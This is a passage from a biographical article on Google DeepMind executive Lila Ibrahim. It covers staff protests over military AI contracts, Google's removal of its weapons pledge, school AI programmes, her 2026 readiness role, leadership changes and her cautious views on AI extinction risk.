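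When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that their technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. An independent ethics board was supposed to oversee its use but met only once, according to TIME's August 2024 article *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. The board was later replaced by Google's AI Principles, which the company had written in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. The principles ruled out weapons but not the sale of other AI services to armed forces.

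In 2021 Ibrahim said publicly that AI should not be used for surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, a position close to the original promise. But by 2024, Google was including DeepMind's technology in the cloud services it sold to governments and militaries, among them Israel's Ministry of Defense.

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees wrote in a letter dated 16 May 2024 that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturers damaged the lab's standing and conflicted with its stated principles. They asked the leadership to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off any military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to keep such customers out in future.

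Ibrahim responded on the company's behalf at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. She added that she had joined and stayed because of Google's record on safe and responsible AI.

This did not really answer the letter, because the employees were worried about what Google's customers would do with DeepMind's technology, and a promise about what DeepMind would build does not address that. Google may also be unable to enforce the contract terms that cover customers' use. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what governments do on its systems. Google said that its Israeli contract was for government ministries' work on its commercial cloud,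 and was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Three months after the letter, the company had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of four AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still online on 30 January. Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, explained the change in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

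Hassabis gave a fuller defence in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that anyone could now download capable models and use them for anything, so a refusal by Google would achieve less than before. He thought the lab had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he considered it the best in the world. He insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

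The critics had the stronger case on that last point. The old principles did include a test of benefits against risks, but they also listed things that Google would not do at all, and Google removed that list. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that vague language had replaced a commitment. Olson, in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, called the pledge one of the company's most important ethical stances. The deletion also directly affected Ibrahim's work, because her council assessed projects against the AI Principles, which no longer excluded weapons. The assurance she had given staff eight months earlier no longer had a published rule behind it.

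In April 2025, about 300 of the lab's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). The dispute continued after Ibrahim left the chief operating officer role for the readiness post in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others agreed that spring to supply AI to the Pentagon, and that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against Google's deal.

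In May 2026, Google DeepMind workers asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 London staff. They wanted independent ethics oversight and the return of the weapons pledge. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* reports that one employee objected to a clause allowing "any lawful purpose" as too vague to mean anything. Google replied that it valued dialogue with employees and was proud to support national security alongside other AI companies.

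### AI in schools

Education had been Ibrahim's main outside interest since her time at Intel, and at DeepMind she made it part of her job. Business Insider credits her with leading several partnerships to bring AI education to schools. The company's main schools programme is Experience AI, which it launched with the Raspberry Pi Foundation in April 2023 to help teachers explain AI to pupils aged 11 to 14. Educators in 130 countries have used it, and Google's charitable arm has given $10 million towards reaching more than two million young people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The two million is a target, and the figures measure reach rather than what pupils learned.

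Google also built LearnLM, a version of its AI for teaching, which Ibrahim says educators and learning experts helped shape. Her argument for AI tutors is close to the one she made for classroom laptops in 2010. She told Masters of Scale that a pupil who has missed one part of fractions may later struggle with algebra, and that an AI tutor could find the gap without making the child feel judged. Gemini can also work with speech and pictures, which could help a dyslexic pupil who finds long texts hard. She does not want AI to replace teachers, and argued that in a class of 38 it would give them more time for individual children.

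Her interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, raised a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study suggesting that overreliance on AI could weaken critical thinking. Ibrahim replied that the technology was not going away and that children should learn to use it for "idea generation versus idea replacement". She compared the worry to earlier fears about calculators. The comparison is limited because a chatbot can do a whole assignment, while a calculator does only the arithmetic. Whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor probably depends on how they use it, and, as with the Portuguese laptops, only a controlled comparison would show whether they do.

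## Preparing the world for advanced AI: her post since 2026, her views on risk, and her honours

Ibrahim became Google DeepMind's first chief AI readiness officer in January 2026, after nearly eight years as its chief operating officer. She told TIME that she expects every AI company to have such an officer some day, to balance the technology's opportunities and risks.

Ibrahim's teams start by trying to forecast what future models will be able to do. They study the consequences in advance so that they are ready to test those abilities and help set policies when they arrive. She applies the findings inside Google and works with scientists, economists and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. For example, if researchers expected a model to be able to do most of a bookkeeper's work within two years, economists could start recording now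 how bookkeepers spend their time, and colleges could rethink what they teach. Without those records, it would be hard to tell later how much the model had changed bookkeepers' work.

Ibrahim told TIME, "We're never going to have as much time to prepare as now." Schools and legislatures often take years to change, while AI companies release new models every few months, so preparation that begins only after a release will usually be late.

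A profile on the recruiting site Stackforce, apparently copied from her own professional profile, lists four groups under her: Frontier AI Global Affairs, the Strategic Initiatives & Public Engagement Lab, the Impact Accelerator and the Responsibility team. Judging by the names, she kept government relations, social impact and responsibility from her old job. The list doesn't include legal affairs or central operations, which she also oversaw in 2025. Ibrahim seems to run fewer departments than before, and more of her work is with people outside the company, though Royle calls the move a promotion and it may have been one in rank.

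Google DeepMind does not appear to have named a new chief operating officer. In 2026 it hired Jasjeet Sekhon, a former Yale professor and chief scientist at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, as chief strategy officer. Hassabis said Sekhon would work with him on strategy "cutting across research, commercialization, policy and more", according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. That role overlaps with Ibrahim's policy work but not with her work running departments, and Hassabis did not present Sekhon as her successor. Several executives may now share her old duties.

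### Agreements with governments

Little seems to be public about what the readiness post has produced. The clearest example is a collaboration in India. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) introduced it on 18 February 2026, along with the company's National Partnerships for AI, through which the company works with governments. Axios (2026) reported the next day that the collaboration was with Indian government agencies and covered science and education. It was one of many company announcements around that month's India AI Impact summit.

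Ibrahim began this kind of work before she changed jobs. On 10 December 2025, while she was still chief operating officer, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) announced closer collaboration with Britain and offered it as a blueprint for other countries. The readiness post therefore looks like a full-time version of that earlier work.

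An agreement with a government does not yet show that a country is better prepared. Better evidence would be a safety institute that tested a model before its release, or a ministry that changed a policy because of a forecast. The agreements also have a commercial side, as Intel's school laptops did, because a government that prepares for AI with Google's help is a likely customer for Google's AI, even if the help is useful.

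Ibrahim wants companies to build AI "for and with communities, so it doesn't just happen to them". The best example from her time at DeepMind is the AlphaFold consultation, in which outside experts changed the company's plans. A partnership between a company and a government does not necessarily give teachers or patients that influence. The national partnerships will meet her standard only if people outside the ministries can change what Google builds.

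### The reshuffle of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, seven months after Ibrahim changed jobs, Google published two staff memos under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In them, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the lab as senior vice-president and now reports to Pichai.

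Hassabis described this as handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities". He meant running the lab as a whole, not the departments that Ibrahim had managed as chief operating officer. He told staff that he felt AGI was close and wanted time for broader questions.

The company was also struggling. Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, had missed a June launch target, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with several former colleagues. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent on the news. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Employees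 saw it as a shift of power from London back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (2026).

Ibrahim kept her post. A week later Royle described her as one of the most senior executives still at the lab, and on 27 August TIME listed her with the same title.

Google has apparently not said whom she reports to now, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned her in his memo. She most likely reports to Kavukcuoglu, since he leads the whole unit. But the areas Pichai specifically assigned to him were Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Ibrahim's work is closer to Hassabis's new work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters".

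Her reporting line matters because readiness work can affect a release only if the people in charge of the models act on it. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and faster releases would leave less time for the preparation Ibrahim wants. She could argue for a delay more easily if she reported to Kavukcuoglu than if she worked mainly with a chair who no longer runs the lab.

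### Extinction risk and the case for giving odds

In May 2023, well before she took this post, Ibrahim signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, which helps explain why the heads of competing companies could all sign it.

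Ibrahim still thinks it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. When Fortune asked how likely extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, adding, "That's the engineer in me."

She bases part of her argument for discussing it on earlier technologies. She said that businesses had talked too little about what could go wrong with the internet and then with social media, and that people making investment decisions had not discussed the risks "in the way that we should have". This may be partly self-criticism, since she joined Kleiner Perkins in 2010, when venture capital firms were investing heavily in social media. The pandemic also reminded her that catastrophes are not always the ones people see coming.

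Two questions keep her up at night: whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing everything it can to maximise the opportunity. She believes that these "go hand in hand". Sometimes they do, as when AlphaFold's confidence scores made its predictions both safer to rely on and more useful. But they can also conflict, because six more months of safety testing would delay any benefits from the model by six months. In the August interviews she did not say which aim should take priority in such cases, and people who agree with her general position are likely to disagree about that.

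Other prominent people do give odds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that the future goes "really, really badly". His estimate has no time limit and could include disasters that most people survive, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

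A numerical estimate lets a government compare a risk with others that it already spends money to reduce. Hinton's range, spread evenly over thirty years, is roughly 0.35 to 0.74 per cent a year. A forecaster who gives a number can also revise it in public when the evidence changes. "Not zero", by contrast, could mean one chance in ten, which would justify stopping almost any project, or one in a billion, which would justify very little action.

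There is very little evidence behind such numbers. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail from tests and records of earlier failures. Nobody has a comparable record for human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. People also drop the conditions attached to numbers as they repeat them. Royle's article explains Amodei's estimate about the future as one about "our existence", which is narrower than the words quoted from him.

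Ibrahim is right to distrust a precise figure, but she could say more than "not zero" without giving one. Engineers with poor data can still give a wide range, and it would help to know whether she thinks the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Her signature on the 2023 statement, which put the risk alongside nuclear war, suggests that she does not consider it negligible.

She is equally sceptical of very optimistic forecasts. Elon Musk has said AI and robots will make goods so cheap that money will not matter in 2036, and Jeff Bezos expects millions of people to be living in space by 2045. "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like," Ibrahim told Fortune. She would rather discuss which diseases AI could help cure, what it could do about extreme weather and industrial waste, and how to spread the benefits beyond the few people who run AI companies.

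Ibrahim's job is to anticipate what AI will do. It is much easier to forecast whether next year's models will be able to write a working computer virus than to forecast how people will live in 2045. Preparation also does not require one correct prediction, because a government can plan for several outcomes at once.

Ibrahim took no position on slowing or pausing AI development in the published versions of her August interviews with Fortune and TIME. She told TIME that responsibility and safety "can't be an afterthought" and that companies need to take "extra steps" to reduce the risks and keep people's trust. Those steps could be anything from more testing to a long delay. The 2023 statement does not show her position either, since someone can sign it and still think development should continue at full speed.

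### Honours and public appointments

Ibrahim's main honours recognise her engineering, her social impact and her influence in AI.

| Recognised for | Year | Honour | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 2010 | Outstanding engineer award | Purdue University |
| Engineering | 2026 | Fellowship | Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Social impact | 2007 | Young Global Leader | World Economic Forum |
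| Social impact | 2010 | Women of Vision award | Anita Borg Institute |
| Influence in AI | 2023 and 2026 | 100 most influential people in AI | TIME |

The fellowship is the most significant of these for her standing as an engineer, because it comes from Britain's national academy for the profession. The academy elected 75 new Fellows at its annual meeting in September 2026 (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2026), and *Engineering better lives* lists Ibrahim among its Fellows. The work that earned her the place is less clear. Her entry gives only her occupations and current title, in almost the same words as her professional profile, while the same page credits another Fellow, Lourdes Agapito, with pioneering ways to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from video. Team4Tech says the academy recognised engineering contributions "from the computing evolution to the AI era", which is broad enough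 to cover Ibrahim's whole career.

The two awards for social impact date from her time at Intel, when she worked on technology in developing countries. The World Economic Forum chose her in the year she moved from Barrett's office to the Emerging Markets Platform Group, and the Anita Borg Institute, which supports women in computing, honoured her shortly before she left Intel.

TIME disclosed in its 2026 profile that it has a technology partnership with Google. This is a possible conflict of interest, although TIME also published the 2024 report on the staff letter against military contracts, which was hardly favourable to the company. Business Insider also included her in its AI Power List in 2024, and AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) apparently placed her fifth. Such lists are good evidence that editors consider her important, but they tend to favour people with senior titles at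 well-known companies.

Ibrahim has also advised the British government as a member of its AI Council, a group of outside experts. She probably joined in 2021, but her speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, confirms only her membership, not the date. According to the same biography, she belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy organisation.

The Champions Speakers Agency says that University College London gave her an honorary doctorate of science in 2025, but the university does not appear to have published anything that confirms it. The agency's biography is not reliable enough to confirm the degree on its own. For example, it dates her appointment as Barrett's chief of staff to 2000, four years too early.
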